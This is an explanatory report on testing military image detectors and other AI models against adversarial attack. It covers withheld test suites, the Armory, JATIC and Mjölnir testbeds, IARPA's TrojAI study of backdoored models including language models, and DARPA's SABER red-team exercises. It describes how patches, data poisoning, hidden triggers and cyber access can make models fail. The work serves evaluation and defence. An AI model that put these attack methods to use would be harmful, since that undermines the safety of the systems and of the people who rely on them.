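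Where testers have both real and synthetic images of the same scenes, they can compare the detector's results on each. Suppose it misses 10 per cent of vehicles in real summer images but only 4 per cent in rendered copies. A miss rate of 6 per cent in rendered snow would then be weak evidence of how it performs in real snow. Even if the two summer figures agreed, the snow model could be wrong, so a few real winter flights are more useful than thousands of extra renderings. The manual requires test plans to state which data are real and which are synthetic, and a suite should score them separately.

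### Public or withheld tests

If anyone can download a suite, outsiders can find wrong labels, reproduce the scores and show that an attack was badly configured. Developers can also train on it, either on purpose or by using a large collection of internet images that includes the suite's. This is called contamination, and it inflates the model's test scores.

Governments and companies increasingly withhold test data for this reason. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* describes DualChem, a set of 600 chemistry questions that the company Scale AI built with a NIST centre. Max Fenkell, a Scale executive, argued that governments need their own tests because models overfit to widely distributed ones. Scale has a commercial interest in that argument, but the Pentagon's independent test set is based on the same reasoning.

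Keeping the test data secret only partly solves the problem, because developers learn something about the data from each published score. Suppose a developer submits 20 versions of a detector, all with a true accuracy of 93 per cent. On 1,000 images, chance typically moves a score by 0.8 points. If the versions make unrelated errors, the best of the 20 will score about 94.5 per cent on average, and the developer will report that one. The suite's operators should limit submissions and regularly replace some of the images.

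Withheld tests are also hard to audit. A losing bidder can't tell whether a poor score came from the detector or from mislabelled images. Governments may be reluctant to disclose even how they test. The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reports that the US administration declined to produce key documents about its voluntary framework, despite an agreement with a non-profit group that had sued for them.

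A defence test suite can give every bidder the specification, the scoring code and a small sample of images, and keep only the remaining images secret. A second government office with no stake in the programme can then check the labels and rerun a few scores.

A high score on hidden data still may not carry over to other data. Jamison (2026), in *NIST Publishes New Guidance to Strengthen AI Benchmark Evaluations*, explains that NIST's guidance distinguishes accuracy on a fixed set of questions from accuracy across a wider population of similar ones. The drone's score of 93 per cent is exact for the 1,000 images it was tested on. For other images of the same kind, it is an estimate with a margin of error of about 1.6 percentage points at 95 per cent confidence, and it may be wrong for roads in another country.

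### Attacks that go out of date

Testers can compare two detectors fairly only if they use the same attacks on both. But a fixed list of attacks becomes less useful as developers learn to defend against it. The Go programs, for example, did well against attacks they had already faced but lost to new ones.

The drone's specification therefore includes two kinds of digital attack. AutoAttack is the same for every model, so its scores can be compared. For the adaptive attack, a skilled team spends a week tailoring attacks to the model, which shows what such a team can do in that time. These results are harder to compare because one team may be better or luckier than another.

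When the suite changes, testers should run some old models on the new version, because scores from different versions are not directly comparable. Suppose last year's detector had a robust accuracy of 41 per cent on version 1 of the suite, and a new detector scores 38 per cent on version 2. If the old detector scores only 33 per cent on version 2, the new detector is better and the attacks in version 2 are stronger.

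### What already exists

The National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency (NGA), which analyses satellite and aerial imagery for the US government, runs the closest thing to a defence standard for image models, a scheme called Accreditation of GEOINT (geospatial intelligence) AI Models. DefenseScoop (2024) described its aim as a new government standard for assessing the robustness and reliability of computer-vision models. The scheme began as a pilot, which NGA (2024) said would evaluate the methods and robustness of a programme's development and test procedures. It is therefore largely a review of how a team builds and tests its model, and NGA's announcement does not mention adversarial attacks.

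By May 2025 the agency had accredited two models, one used in NGA Maven, a targeting programme with 20,000 active users, and the other developed by another intelligence agency. Whitworth (2025), in *VADM Whitworth Delivers Keynote at 2025 GEOINT Symposium*, said the agency had developed criteria for a model card, a short document that describes a model's intended uses and measured performance, and invited others to apply. In 2026 the agency opened a campaign for companies, which was due to run until 21 July, according to SpaceWatch.Global. ISS Tracker's *NGA pushes AI adoption as demand grows for always-on intelligence* (2026) describes a 90-day process and suggests that accredited firms could have an advantage when bidding for contracts. A buyer should ask an accredited firm which attacks, if any, its own test procedures included.

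NIST's Artificial Intelligence Technology Evaluation (AITE) is a better model for handling withheld data. Data owners submit a dataset and a task, developers submit models, and NIST runs the models on data the developers never see. NIST launched it on 24 July with three tests and results from one model (NIST, 2026). The *AITE Overview* lists 641 trials on controlling quantum dots (tiny semiconductor devices), 10,000 on human gene variants and 3,000 on recognising public-safety events in imagery. The public-safety test uses a detection cost function. None of the three test descriptions mentions an attacker.

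Participation is voluntary and NIST publishes every result. NIST plans to expand to hundreds of tasks and to accept sensitive but unclassified operational data, so a military service could eventually submit some drone images. NIST's *FAQs* warn users not to expect similar performance on new data and tasks.

Public image and radar datasets usually contain no adversarial inputs. MSTAR, which the US Air Force and DARPA collected in the 1990s, contains radar images of military vehicles such as the T-72 tank. In its most common test, developers train models on images taken at 17 degrees below the horizontal and test them on images taken at 15 degrees, a very small change in conditions. xView, a satellite-image dataset that the Pentagon's innovation unit and NGA released in 2018, has about a million labelled objects, mostly civilian objects such as buildings and buses.

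Language tests have a similar gap. *WARBENCH* notes that existing military tests mostly measure tactical success, while AgentDojo includes an attacker but sets only everyday tasks. The Pentagon's medical pilot may help fill the gap if the promised datasets appear. But a planning agent will remain hard to test with any fixed suite. Smith reports NIST's view that automated benchmarks work best for structured tasks with stable, verifiable answers, and less well where people take part.

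Outside defence, the US Energy Department offers an AI testbed, Mjölnir, with built-in attacks. Grid operators and their suppliers can upload a model, attack it and compare its robustness with that of other models, according to FedScoop's *DOE launches AI testbed to evaluate models for energy operations*.

| Resource | Contents | Access | Includes an attacker? |
|---|---|---|---|
| NGA accreditation | Review of development and test procedures for image models | Government teams and companies apply | Not mentioned in the launch announcement |
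| NIST's evaluation | Three scientific and public-safety tasks | Anyone who accepts the rules can submit a model, but the data stay hidden | Not in the published descriptions |
| MSTAR | Radar images of military vehicles | Public | No |
| xView | Satellite images, mostly of civilian objects | Public | No |
| APRICOT | 1,011 photographs of adversarial patches | Public | Yes, with fixed patches |
| AgentDojo | Everyday tasks for language-model agents | Public | Yes, through planted text |
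| Mjölnir | Adversarial tests of uploaded models | Energy organisations | Yes |

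## Software testbeds for running the tests

A testbed is the software, simulator or range on which a test suite runs. The drone's one-page specification sets the images, attacks and scores, but someone still has to write the code that connects them to the model. A shared testbed saves each programme from writing its own. *Test and Evaluation of AI Enabled Capabilities*, a briefing from the Pentagon's AI office (CDAO), cites a survey in which programmes were paying for their own test tools but still wanted common ones.

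### One evaluation from start to finish

Armory is an open-source testbed that Two Six Technologies developed for DARPA. To test the drone's model in it, a tester first loads the model and the 1,000 stored images, then adds a wrapper to the model. The wrapper is a thin layer of code that makes every model respond to the same commands, so an attack program can get an answer or a gradient however the developers built the model. Armory's *getting started* guide shows an image classifier wrapped for the Adversarial Robustness Toolbox (ART), a library of attacks and defences from IBM. The tester has to specify the image size and the range of pixel values in the wrapper.

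It is easy to get the brightness range wrong. The laboratory tester's limit of 0.03 is meant for brightness values from 0 to 1, but the values in the guide's example run from −1 to 1, so 0.03 is only 1.5 per cent of the range instead of 3 per cent. A tester who copied the limit without converting it would run the attack at half strength and report a robust accuracy that was too high.

Armory divides an evaluation into chains, each with its own dataset, model, scores and, if needed, changes to the images. The "benign" chain runs the unaltered images, and the drone's model gets 930 right. If the tester had got only 700 where the developers reported 930, the wrapper would probably be at fault, and the tester should fix it before running any attacks. The "attack" chain uses the same images and model but adds an attack. If the model now gets 530 right, the attack caused the drop of 400, because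 nothing else changed.

Finally, the testbed stores a record that lets another laboratory repeat the run. Armory's *experiment tracking* guide describes how Armory keeps this record in MLflow, a program for logging machine-learning experiments. Each run has a parent record, which contains a separate record of each chain's settings, scores and saved outputs. Armory logs a function's settings automatically only if the tester has marked that function for tracking, so some settings may be missing if the tester forgets.

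The original Armory also ran each evaluation in a container, a package that holds a program together with the software it depends on. A container keeps the software the same, but the processor can still vary. The processor affected results in the AlphaDogfight contest, so the record should name the hardware too.

### DARPA's GARD programme

Armory came out of DARPA's GARD programme. The original call for proposals, *Guaranteeing AI Robustness Against Deception (GARD)*, asked for theory, algorithms and ways to evaluate them. Most defences at the time worked only against particular attacks, and DARPA wanted ones that worked against broad categories of attack. It planned to judge them in scenarios because it thought the usual simple measures might have little to do with security.

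In December 2021, DARPA publicly released the resulting tools, developed jointly by Two Six Technologies, IBM, MITRE, the University of Chicago and Google Research (DARPA, 2021). Armory takes most of its attacks from ART. MITRE supplied datasets and scenarios, and the APRICOT photographs provide physical patches. Google Research contributed "test dummies", defences its researchers know to be broken. The dummies are meant for training, but a laboratory could also use them to check its own testing, because if its staff report that a dummy is robust, their attack is faulty.

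An Armory scenario combines a threat model with data and scores. In the speaker-identification scenario, the attacker wants either to avoid recognition or to pass as someone else, and may have white-box or black-box knowledge. The scores include accuracy and how much computation the attack requires. The scenario assumes a perfect acoustic channel, so the altered sound reaches the model exactly as the attacker computed it. A loudspeaker in a real room would distort the sound, much as printing and photography distort a patch.

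The Pentagon requested $10 million for the programme in fiscal 2024, when it was due to wind down, and no further money for 2025. DefenseScoop's *DARPA transitions new technology to shield military AI systems from trickery* quotes Matt Turek, a deputy director of a DARPA office, as saying that some of the tools had gone to CDAO, which could adapt them for military use. The article does not name any fielded system that uses them.

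Two Six Technologies replaced the original Armory testbed with Armory-library, a simpler package funded by DARPA and an Army contract for CDAO's testing programme. The developers said they would archive the old version in 2024 and do no further work on it. A June 2026 listing by Ecosyste.ms, an index of open-source software, shows no change to the old code in more than two years. A laboratory can still use the old version to reproduce earlier Armory scores, but shouldn't build a new test suite on it.

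### A street-scene baseline

Armory's *CARLA Object Detection Baseline Evaluations* gives reference results for an object detector on street scenes from CARLA, a driving simulator. Each cell of the published table holds a pair of figures, such as 0.76/0.72. The first is for the undefended detector, and the second is for the same detector with a defence, in this case JPEG compression of the incoming image. Separating the pairs makes the table easier to read. These are the results for 31 development images and an attack called Robust DPatch, which spent up to 2,000 steps designing a patch:

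| Score | No attack, undefended | No attack, defended | Attack, undefended | Attack, defended |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean average precision | 0.76 | 0.72 | 0.68 | 0.66 |
| True positive rate | 75% | 71% | 67% | 65% |
| Misclassification rate | 6% | 6% | 6% | 7% |
| Disappearance rate | 19% | 22% | 27% | 28% |
| Hallucinations per image | 3.97 | 3.48 | 4.48 | 3.65 |

Armory's *metrics package* defines the last four scores. To decide whether a box that the detector draws matches a real object, the software divides the area that the drawn box and the true box share by the area that they cover together. A real object counts as a true positive if this ratio and the detector's confidence are both above set thresholds and the label is right. It counts as misclassified if only the label is wrong. The disappearance rate is what remains:

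disappearance rate = 1 − true positive rate − misclassification rate

The undefended detector missed about 19 of every 100 real objects before the attack (1 − 0.75 − 0.06 = 0.19) and about 27 after it (1 − 0.67 − 0.06 = 0.27), so the patch made it miss about eight more. Even without an attack, the detector produced almost four hallucinations per image, which are confident boxes that match no real object.

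The defence made the detector worse, even though it reduced the fall in average precision under attack on the development images from 0.08 to 0.06. The defended detector started from a lower score and was still worse under attack. On a separate set of 20 test images, it scored 0.64 under attack, against 0.72 for the undefended one. Reporting only the size of the fall on the development images would have made the defence look helpful.

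A sample of 31 images is too small to measure a modest effect precisely. The true positive rate fell by 8 points, but the table doesn't show how much the fall varied between images. If the standard deviation was 20 points, the 95 per cent margin of error would be about 2 × 20 / √31, or 7 points, and the actual fall could be from 1 to 15 points. With a standard deviation of 25 points, the margin would be 9 points, and the whole fall could be due to chance.

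Larger effects are clear even in so few images. A second attack, Adversarial Patch, cut the undefended detector's average precision on the same 31 images to 0.54 and raised hallucinations to 22 per image. Armory gives no figure for the defended detector under this attack because gradients could not pass through the compression code. An attacker could substitute a smooth approximation of the compression, so the missing figure is not evidence that the defence works.

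Armory's later tables include another test with Adversarial Patch, using larger steps and a different search method. In that test, average precision fell from 0.78 to 0.01 on 20 images. The images and the version of Armory had also changed, so the attack settings may not explain the whole difference from the earlier result. But a buyer who saw only "tested against Adversarial Patch" could not tell which settings had been used.

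The later tables also show why average precision should be reported with the other scores. In one test of Robust DPatch, average precision fell from 0.74 to 0.32, while the true positive rate fell only from 80 to 78 per cent. The patch had raised hallucinations from 3.6 to 30.3 per image. A drone with this fault would still find nearly all the trucks it found before, but it would also report many more that weren't there.

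### The Pentagon's JATIC tools

CDAO's Joint AI Test Infrastructure Capability (JATIC) is a collection of Python libraries for testing models. JATIC covers only the model and its data, the first of CDAO's four levels of AI testing, so that the same tools can serve many missions. JATIC started with image classifiers and object detectors.

The libraries work together through MAITE, a set of shared protocols. A protocol specifies what a piece of code must accept and return. For example, a detector might have to accept a batch of images and return boxes, labels and confidence scores. Once a detector fits the protocol, a developer can use it with any tool that follows the same protocol. In NRTK's *Demonstrating Resolution and Noise Transformations*, the tester wraps the model, the image, the change to the image and the scores, then runs the evaluation.

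Attacks come from the Hardened Extension of ART (HEART), which IBM built with CDAO, according to *Adversarial AI Testing & Evaluation*. HEART is a selection of ART's attacks for defence uses, with guides and an application for people who write little code. Its attacks differ in the knowledge they need, the kind of change they make and whether an attacker could carry them out physically. HEART's *Evaluation Metrics* page recommends reporting a model's performance at different levels of attacker effort, such as the size of the change or the number of queries. This suits the scenario of a workshop with a captured drone, because a commander could see how much worse the detector performs after 10,000 queries than after 100.

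Ready-made attacks do not replace adaptive ones, which are redesigned for a particular defence. CDAO's guides aim to get testers without machine-learning expertise 80 to 90 per cent of the way to a solution, and this redesign is probably part of the remaining 10 to 20 per cent. The standard attacks also need checking, because HEART builds on ART, whose version of APGD did much worse in AttackBench than the same attack in another library. A laboratory should therefore first try HEART's attacks on a model whose weaknesses it already knows.

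The Natural Robustness Toolkit (NRTK) tests models against distribution shift that arises without an opponent. It alters images to imitate the effects of particular sensors, including noise and lower resolution. According to Kitware's *CDAO JATIC*, the company developed NRTK from earlier research with the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency. Kitware then received $2.2 million for another year of work on NRTK and a companion toolkit, which highlights the parts of an image that influenced a model's answer.

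NRTK's demonstration uses the detector's own answers on the unaltered image as the "ground truth" for judging its answers on the altered ones. This measures whether the answers change, and it works even when nobody has labelled the image. But it doesn't penalise a detector that misses a truck in both versions. For the drone, testers would also have to supply true labels.

Several of these tools were still available in mid-2026. NRTK had reached version 1.0.4 by June, and HEART's documentation, which still relied on MAITE, was online in July. The Linux Foundation's AI and data foundation maintains ART. Online documentation is weak evidence that anyone is still fixing faults, so a programme should check the date of a tool's latest release before depending on it.

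### TrojAI and its hidden models

IARPA, the intelligence agencies' research body, ran a programme called TrojAI to test software that inspects AI models for backdoors. The models, usually the thing being tested, served as the test data. Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues (2026) report in *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* that NIST and its partners trained 19,264 models, about half of them with a backdoor. The models ranged from tiny networks for spotting malware to language models with up to 9 billion parameters.

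NIST usually released some models for training and kept two further sets hidden. Teams submitted their detectors in containers, at most about twice a day. NIST ran each one on a virtual machine with no internet connection and returned only the results and logs, so teams couldn't examine the hidden models by hand and their containers couldn't send the models out. This slowed debugging, because research code often needs its author's help to run. NIST added a small trial server where teams could find software faults before the real test.

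The second hidden set was meant to catch teams that had tuned their detectors to the first through repeated submissions. In the image-classification round that NIST checked, detectors often did better on the released models than on the hidden ones, but not much better on the first hidden set than on the second. Repeated submissions had apparently revealed little about the first hidden set, at least with that limit on how many a team could make.

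NIST also had to change its main score, which was originally cross-entropy. For each model, this is −ln(q), where q is the probability that the detector gave to the right answer, so lower is better. A detector that always gives a probability of 50 per cent scores 0.69. One that gives a clean model a 99 per cent probability of being poisoned scores 4.6 on that model. Teams soon learned to avoid extreme probabilities, which improved their scores without making their detectors better at finding backdoors.

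NIST switched to the area under the ROC curve, or AUC. This is the chance that a detector gives a randomly chosen poisoned model a higher score than a randomly chosen clean one, so random guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect detector scores 1. In one malware round, a detector based on simple statistics of the parameters had an AUC of 0.72 but a cross-entropy of 0.97. It ranked models better than chance, but its probabilities were worse than giving every model a 50 per cent chance of being poisoned. A good AUC is not enough for a military buyer with a single suspect model, because someone still has to choose the score at which to reject it.

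The choice of test models also affected the results. In one language-model round, NIST included a poisoned model only if each of its triggers worked more than 95 per cent of the time. Four teams' best detectors got a perfect AUC on that round's 12 test models. Reese and colleagues then tried the detectors on 12 models with less reliable backdoors, and the worst result was close to chance. But in an earlier question-answering round, the same kind of change lowered the median AUC by less than 0.05. An enemy who can show the trigger many times doesn't need it to work every time, so a test suite should include unreliable backdoors.

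False alarms were also a persistent problem. Some clean models had learned misleading shortcuts from their training data, such as linking cows with grass, and the detectors flagged these as backdoors. Reese and colleagues conclude that removing a backdoor completely without harming the model's ordinary performance remains an unsolved problem.

### Mjölnir and the Pentagon's planned harness

The Energy Department built its Mjölnir testbed with Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory. The testbed works more like Armory, because users supply the models they attack. FedScoop reports that it also measures how easily an attacker can make a model leak information, which would matter for a detector trained on classified imagery. No comparison of named models seems to be public.

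In March 2026 the Defense Innovation Unit, which buys commercial technology for the Pentagon, asked companies for an "evaluation harness". DefenseScoop's *Pentagon, IC want industry to provide an ‘evaluation harness’ to standardize testing* (2026) describes the project, MYSTIC DEPOT, a joint effort with the Office of the Director of National Intelligence. The harness would connect to any AI system, run tests, score the results and keep monitoring new versions. It would have to work on classified networks and on computers with no outside connection. It would also simulate damaged communications, run automated attacks and compare how well people and AI perform separately and together.

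The unit wanted benchmarks as well as software. ExecutiveGov's *DOW, ODNI Seek AI Evaluation Harness, Benchmark Proposals* says the benchmarks should resist gaming and use open models to set baselines. Companies had 13 days to respond, until 24 March. The notice is evidence of what the Pentagon wants, but no award seems to have become public by early December 2026, so it doesn't show whether anyone can deliver it.

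| Testbed | What users submit | What they test it against | Position in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original Armory | A model or a defence | Known attacks in set scenarios | Development has ended |
| JATIC tools | Nothing; users run the tools themselves | Attacks and simulated sensor effects | HEART and NRTK available in mid-2026 |
| TrojAI | A program that finds or removes backdoors | Hidden clean and poisoned models | Programme over, final report in January |
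| Mjölnir | A model | Built-in attacks | Launched in April |
| MYSTIC DEPOT | Any AI system | Government benchmarks, attacks and degraded networks | No public award |

### What a common interface leaves open

MAITE lets different tools use the same detector, but it doesn't specify the data, the pass mark, the strength of the attack or which parts of the system count as the model. The drone's test article includes the software that rescales each image and the threshold for reporting a vehicle. If one laboratory wraps these together with the network and another wraps only the network, both can follow the protocol and still test different things. The second laboratory's attack would skip the rescaling, which might have blurred away the harmful pattern.

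The thresholds for matching boxes also affect the error counts. Suppose a truck fills a box 20 pixels long and 10 wide, and the detector draws a box of the same size but shifted 5 pixels lengthwise. The boxes share 150 pixels and together cover 250, a ratio of 0.6. With a threshold of 0.5, the detector has found the truck. With a threshold of 0.7, the same box counts under Armory's definitions as two errors, a disappearance and a hallucination, even though an operator looking at the screen would still see the truck.

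Peck, a Defense News correspondent, reports that the planned harness must also give "no systemic advantage to particular architectures or vendors". This is difficult because a company that sells access to a closed model may give testers only the model's answers, while an open model's parameters are available to any tester. If the harness uses all the access it has to each model, the open model faces the harder test. If it uses only black-box attacks on both, the comparison is fairer but is weaker evidence of how a model would withstand an enemy who has captured a device and read out its parameters. The buyer could write into the contract that every bidder must hand over its parameters for testing, as the Pentagon's manual already provides for the operational testing of supervised models.

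## Red-team trials under field conditions

In a software testbed, the tester gives the attack program the model and the images. An enemy has to get a copy of the model or work without one, and then place the attack in front of a sensor, whatever the weather. A red team on a test range can face the same difficulties. Such trials are rare, and researchers disagree about what they would find.

### Whether the attacks are practical

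In *Operational Feasibility of Adversarial Attacks Against Artificial Intelligence* (2022), written for the research organisation RAND, Zhang, Hartnett and colleagues concluded that attacks designed to hide objects pose less risk to US forces than academic research implies. They imagined American forces using cameras, radar and intercepted speech to look for a valuable enemy asset, and asked how the enemy could hide it from the models that sort this material.

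Zhang and colleagues drove a Jeep through woodland and high desert while a drone filmed it from heights of up to 400 feet. They had complete knowledge of the three detectors they were trying to fool. Patches added digitally to stored images cut detection almost to zero. Printed patches stopped working once the drone was above about 100 feet (30 metres), because the camera could no longer resolve the pattern. The team estimates that hiding something from a distant surveillance aircraft would take a patch at least as large as a football field.

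Crude methods sometimes reduced accuracy more than adversarial attacks did. Speaker-identification software was right 82 per cent of the time on unaltered Mandarin recordings and 70 per cent after a well-known adversarial attack. Added static lowered the figure to 56 per cent, and a lower sampling rate cut it to 32 per cent. In simulated radar images, corner reflectors lowered a detector's mean average precision from 57 to 32 per cent, but retraining on such images brought it back to 56.

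The conclusion is broader than these experiments support. The speech attack came from research on fooling transcription software, so it was at a disadvantage in a test of speaker identification. The retrained radar detector was tested only with a reflector at the centre of each vehicle, whereas Lemeire and colleagues searched for the positions that did the most harm. The height limit depends on the camera and the size of the patch. In Du and colleagues' trial, roof panels lowered a detector's confidence at camera heights of 40 and 60 metres.

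Zhang and colleagues also calculate that if a patch hid a moving vehicle in 99 per cent of video frames, the detector would still find it once every 3.3 seconds. This treats the frames as independent, but misses may be correlated, so the detector could miss the vehicle for an entire pass.

Zhang and colleagues' own data also suggest that an attacker may not need to know much about a model. On the tiny CIFAR-10 pictures, a one-step attack cut a simple model's accuracy from 73 to 8 per cent when the attacker had its parameters. When the attacker knew neither the training data nor the model's design, accuracy still fell to 18 per cent. Secrecy therefore preserved only 10 percentage points of accuracy, although they suspect that the pictures are so uniform that the attacker's stand-in model was unusually close to the real one.

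The RAND study left out decoys and attacks over a computer network. The National Academies' *AI Technical Risks Under Operational Conditions* (2023), written by a committee advising the US Air Force, describes cyber access as the most likely route to a model, its data or its output. The committee agreed with RAND that attacks requiring unimpeded access to a model are unlikely to be practical against systems with ordinary protections. But it noted that an attack developed on a more accessible model may transfer to the real one, and that camouflage and deception need no access. *Surveying the Operational Cybersecurity and Supply Chain Threat Landscape* (2025) likewise describes cyber attacks on AI as often more practical than mathematical ones, provided the attacker can get into the system.

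DARPA's *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER)* (2025), a call for research proposals, treats laboratory results as an upper bound on how well attacks work, and leaves open whether attacks reach that bound in practice. The programme's web page, *SABER*, says the operational risks "remain largely unknown". But the upper bound applies to each method by itself, and an enemy might combine methods, for example by breaking into a network to learn about a model and then designing a physical pattern to fool it.

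All three agree that laboratory success rates may overstate what an enemy could achieve with the same method. To find out by how much, a red team would have to start with the access a real enemy might have, attack a complete system with all its sensors, and record the cost. It would also need to compare its results with what netting, jamming or plain decoys achieve for the same money. If the team could match a camouflage net only after months of work and with access to the model's parameters, RAND's conclusion would hold for that system. If it could instead steal some training data and stop the mission within a week, the attacks that RAND left out would be the more urgent problem.

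### The SABER exercises

DARPA designed SABER to run trials of this kind. The programme manager, Bastian (2025), in *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER)*, states its hypothesis: a red team with the latest techniques and tools can assess battlefield AI more effectively than a team without them. The techniques are of four kinds:

- physical, such as printed patterns placed in the surroundings;
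- adversarial AI, which means computing inputs or training data that make a model fail;
- cyber, which means breaking into the computers that hold the data or the model;
- electronic warfare, which means sending signals that disturb the sensors.

The team may combine these, but the attack has to work through the AI. For example, the team may corrupt a vehicle's camera data so that the vehicle steers badly, but it may not take over the steering directly. Bastian said in SIGNAL Media's *DOD Agency Propelling the Evolution of AI Red Teaming* that earlier work had focused too much on the model and neglected the sensors, data links and surroundings.

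SABER has two exercises, both with systems that could enter service within one to three years:

| | First exercise | Second exercise |
|---|---|---|
| System | Self-driving ground vehicle | Rotary-wing drone |
| Likely sensors | Optical and thermal cameras, satellite navigation, radar and lidar (laser ranging) | Optical and perhaps thermal cameras |
| Red team's aim | Lower the vehicle's average speed towards its goal | Make reconnaissance or strike missions fail |
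| Planned months | 5 to 13 | 14 to 22 |

The red team has to consider several sensors at once. Zhang and colleagues expected a combination of sensors to defeat most attacks, but they also described an accident in which such a combination failed. In 2018 an Uber test car with cameras, radar and lidar killed a pedestrian in Arizona. The car's software changed her label at least six times in the last 5.6 seconds before the crash, and each time it discarded the record of her earlier movement.

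Each exercise has four experiments of about a week, in its first, third, sixth and ninth months. The red team uses only existing tools in the first experiment, to set the baseline. DARPA said it would not give the team passwords, model parameters or hidden ways into the system beforehand. According to DARPA's *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER) Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ)* (2025), the experiments will nevertheless compare white-box, grey-box, black-box and hidden-box access. That comparison could show how much secrecy protects a system in the field, which RAND's experiment on tiny images could not.

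The design is a weaker test of the hypothesis about tools. By the ninth month, the team will have already run three experiments with the same vehicle, so part of any improvement will come from practice. A better test would give two equally skilled teams the same unfamiliar system, and give only one of them the new tools.

SABER also leaves out generative AI, so its results won't apply to planning agents built on language models.

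### The effectiveness score

DARPA combines the damage, time and cost of an attack in one score:

score = 1 / (a × P + b × T + c × C)

P is the system's performance under attack divided by its performance with no attack. T and C are the time and cost of producing and delivering the attack, each scaled to between 0 and 1. The weights a, b and c add up to 1, and DARPA can change them between exercises. The target is a score 10 per cent above the baseline in the third month, 20 per cent in the sixth and 40 per cent in the ninth.

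In an invented example, P, T and C have weights of 0.5, 0.25 and 0.25. An attack slows the vehicle from 20 to 16 kilometres an hour, so P is 0.8, and T and C are both 0.6. The score is 1 / (0.4 + 0.15 + 0.15), or 1.43. Months later, the team achieves the same slowdown with T and C at 0.2, and the score rises to 1 / (0.4 + 0.05 + 0.05), or 2.0. The team has met the 40 per cent target, although the attack slows the vehicle no more than before.

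That might be a real gain for an enemy, since a quick, cheap attack is easier to repeat. But with these weights, a team that did nothing at no cost would also score 1 / 0.5 = 2.0. DARPA says the measure should reveal trade-offs rather than pick a single best attack. Anyone judging a system from these exercises would need to see P, T and C separately.

### Contracts and results so far

DARPA had planned to start in November 2025, but the first known contracts date from February 2026. BAE Systems won $3.9 million, according to Military Aerospace's *BAE Systems to help defend military artificial intelligence (AI) from data poisoning* (2026). BidPulsar, a contract database, lists a $4.7 million contract for Lockheed Martin. HigherGov, another database, records 51 bids for that contract and an end date of 31 January 2028. In May, Kitware (2026) announced a two-year, $4 million contract to develop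 physical attacks and take part in field tests.

If February was the programme's first month, the first exercise began in June 2026, and three of its four experiments should have taken place by the end of November. As of early December, no results seem to be public. This is weak evidence of how the experiments went, because much of the work is secret and researchers need DARPA's approval to publish.

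### From cooperative search to adversarial assessment

Military cyber testers already work through six phases. In the cooperative ones, they look for weaknesses with the help of the system's developers or owners. In the adversarial ones, a team plays the enemy. Bastian proposes the same sequence for AI. The right-hand column shows what each phase might involve for the imaginary drone:

| Phase | Example for the drone detector |
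|---|---|
| Understand the security requirements | State which attacks the detector must withstand |
| Characterise the attack surface, the points an attacker could reach | List the camera, training images, model files and radio links |
| Cooperative search for vulnerabilities | Run white-box attacks with the developers' help |
| Adversarial developmental test | Attack a prototype with limited access, while engineers can still change it |
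| Cooperative vulnerability and penetration assessment | Examine the finished drone with its operators' help |
| Adversarial assessment | Try to keep a vehicle hidden while a real unit searches for it |

In March 2025 Bastian judged that AI testing had reached only a rough version of the first three phases, with testers looking for weaknesses in isolation, and that the last three phases did not exist. The Pentagon's manual 5000.101 already required attacks on AI in live-fire tests, and SABER would provide a worked example of how to run such attacks.

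Zhang and colleagues suggest four questions that fit the early phases. Does the enemy want to interfere with this mission? What could it plausibly do to the model's output? What resources would it need to do that? How could the defender respond, and what resources would the response take?

If a programme skipped the cooperative phases, its red team might spend the whole week of the adversarial assessment trying to get into a network and never reach the detector. With only cooperative tests, a commander would have a list of weaknesses but not know whether an enemy could find or use them. SABER is closer to an adversarial assessment, because DARPA rules out back-and-forth between the red team and the system's owners during the exercises. The red team will share its findings, but improving the systems is outside the programme.

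### What to record

A field trial is expensive, and its results are hard to interpret later if the testers write down only which attacks worked. This invented record covers one line of attack on the drone:

| Entry | Example |
|---|---|
| Access | Published photographs of the drone, no copy of the model |
| Effort | Three people for nine days, and $6,000 of materials and computing |
| Attempts | Five patterns designed, two abandoned, three flown in 20 passes each |
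| Effect on the model | Vehicle missed in 12 of 20 passes with the best pattern and 4 of 20 with a random one |
| Effect on the mission | Vehicle found within an hour in 7 of 10 searches with the best pattern and 9 of 10 with none |

The record should include the abandoned patterns because they were part of the work needed to find the one that succeeded. It should also include the patterns that failed in the field, because the best of three may have done well partly by luck. The team should fly that pattern again before quoting 12 out of 20. Zhang and colleagues could not reproduce some published attacks and suspected that the original papers had shown only favourable examples.

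In this record, the pattern has a large effect on single passes but a much smaller one on the mission, because the unit can fly over the field again or notice tracks leading to the vehicle. Ten searches in each condition are too few to show that the difference between seven and nine is real. Reporting only the single-pass result would exaggerate the danger, while reporting only the mission result could hide a weakness that would matter when there is time for only one pass.

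Control runs matter here too, because SABER's ground vehicle will face increasingly difficult terrain, and mud could slow it as much as an attack. Testers should also save the model's output throughout each run so they can check whether the AI made the intended error or the vehicle slowed for some other reason.

Trials should also record how operators react, because the National Academies committee found that the effect of adversarial attacks on people working with AI is poorly understood. Zhang and colleagues give a reason to time those reactions. In the radio and radar contest of the Second World War, they note, an advantage went to the side that was quicker to recognise that the enemy had defeated a device, withdraw it and field a replacement. They expect a software update to take hours and retraining personnel to take weeks, but the time needed to notice an attack could vary greatly.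 Operators may be especially slow to notice an attack that hides a vehicle, because they see nothing unusual.

### When the red team finds nothing

Suppose a buyer thinks there is a 60 per cent chance that a detector has a weakness an enemy could exploit. A red team tests the detector for a week and finds nothing. If the weakness exists, the team had a 30 per cent chance of finding it. Out of 100 such detectors, 60 would have a weakness, and the team would miss it in 42 of them. It would also find nothing in the 40 sound ones. So 42 of the 82 detectors with clean reports would be vulnerable, and the buyer's estimate should fall only from 60 to 51 per cent.

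A team that finds the weakness 90 per cent of the time would miss it in only six detectors. A detector with a clean report would then have a 6 in 46, or 13 per cent, chance of being vulnerable. The value of a clean report therefore depends on the team's chance of finding a weakness that exists, and trial reports seldom give that figure.

Testers can estimate this chance by planting known weaknesses in copies of the detector, without telling the red team which copies have them. If the team finds only three of ten planted weaknesses, its reports of finding none deserve little trust. The estimate is rough because planted weaknesses may be easier or harder to find than natural ones.

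A range also limits what the team may try. DARPA excludes from SABER any technique classified above Secret, so a hostile state may have methods that the red team was not allowed to use. It may also have years to prepare, whereas each SABER experiment lasts about a week.

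## Airworthiness and qualification of learned components

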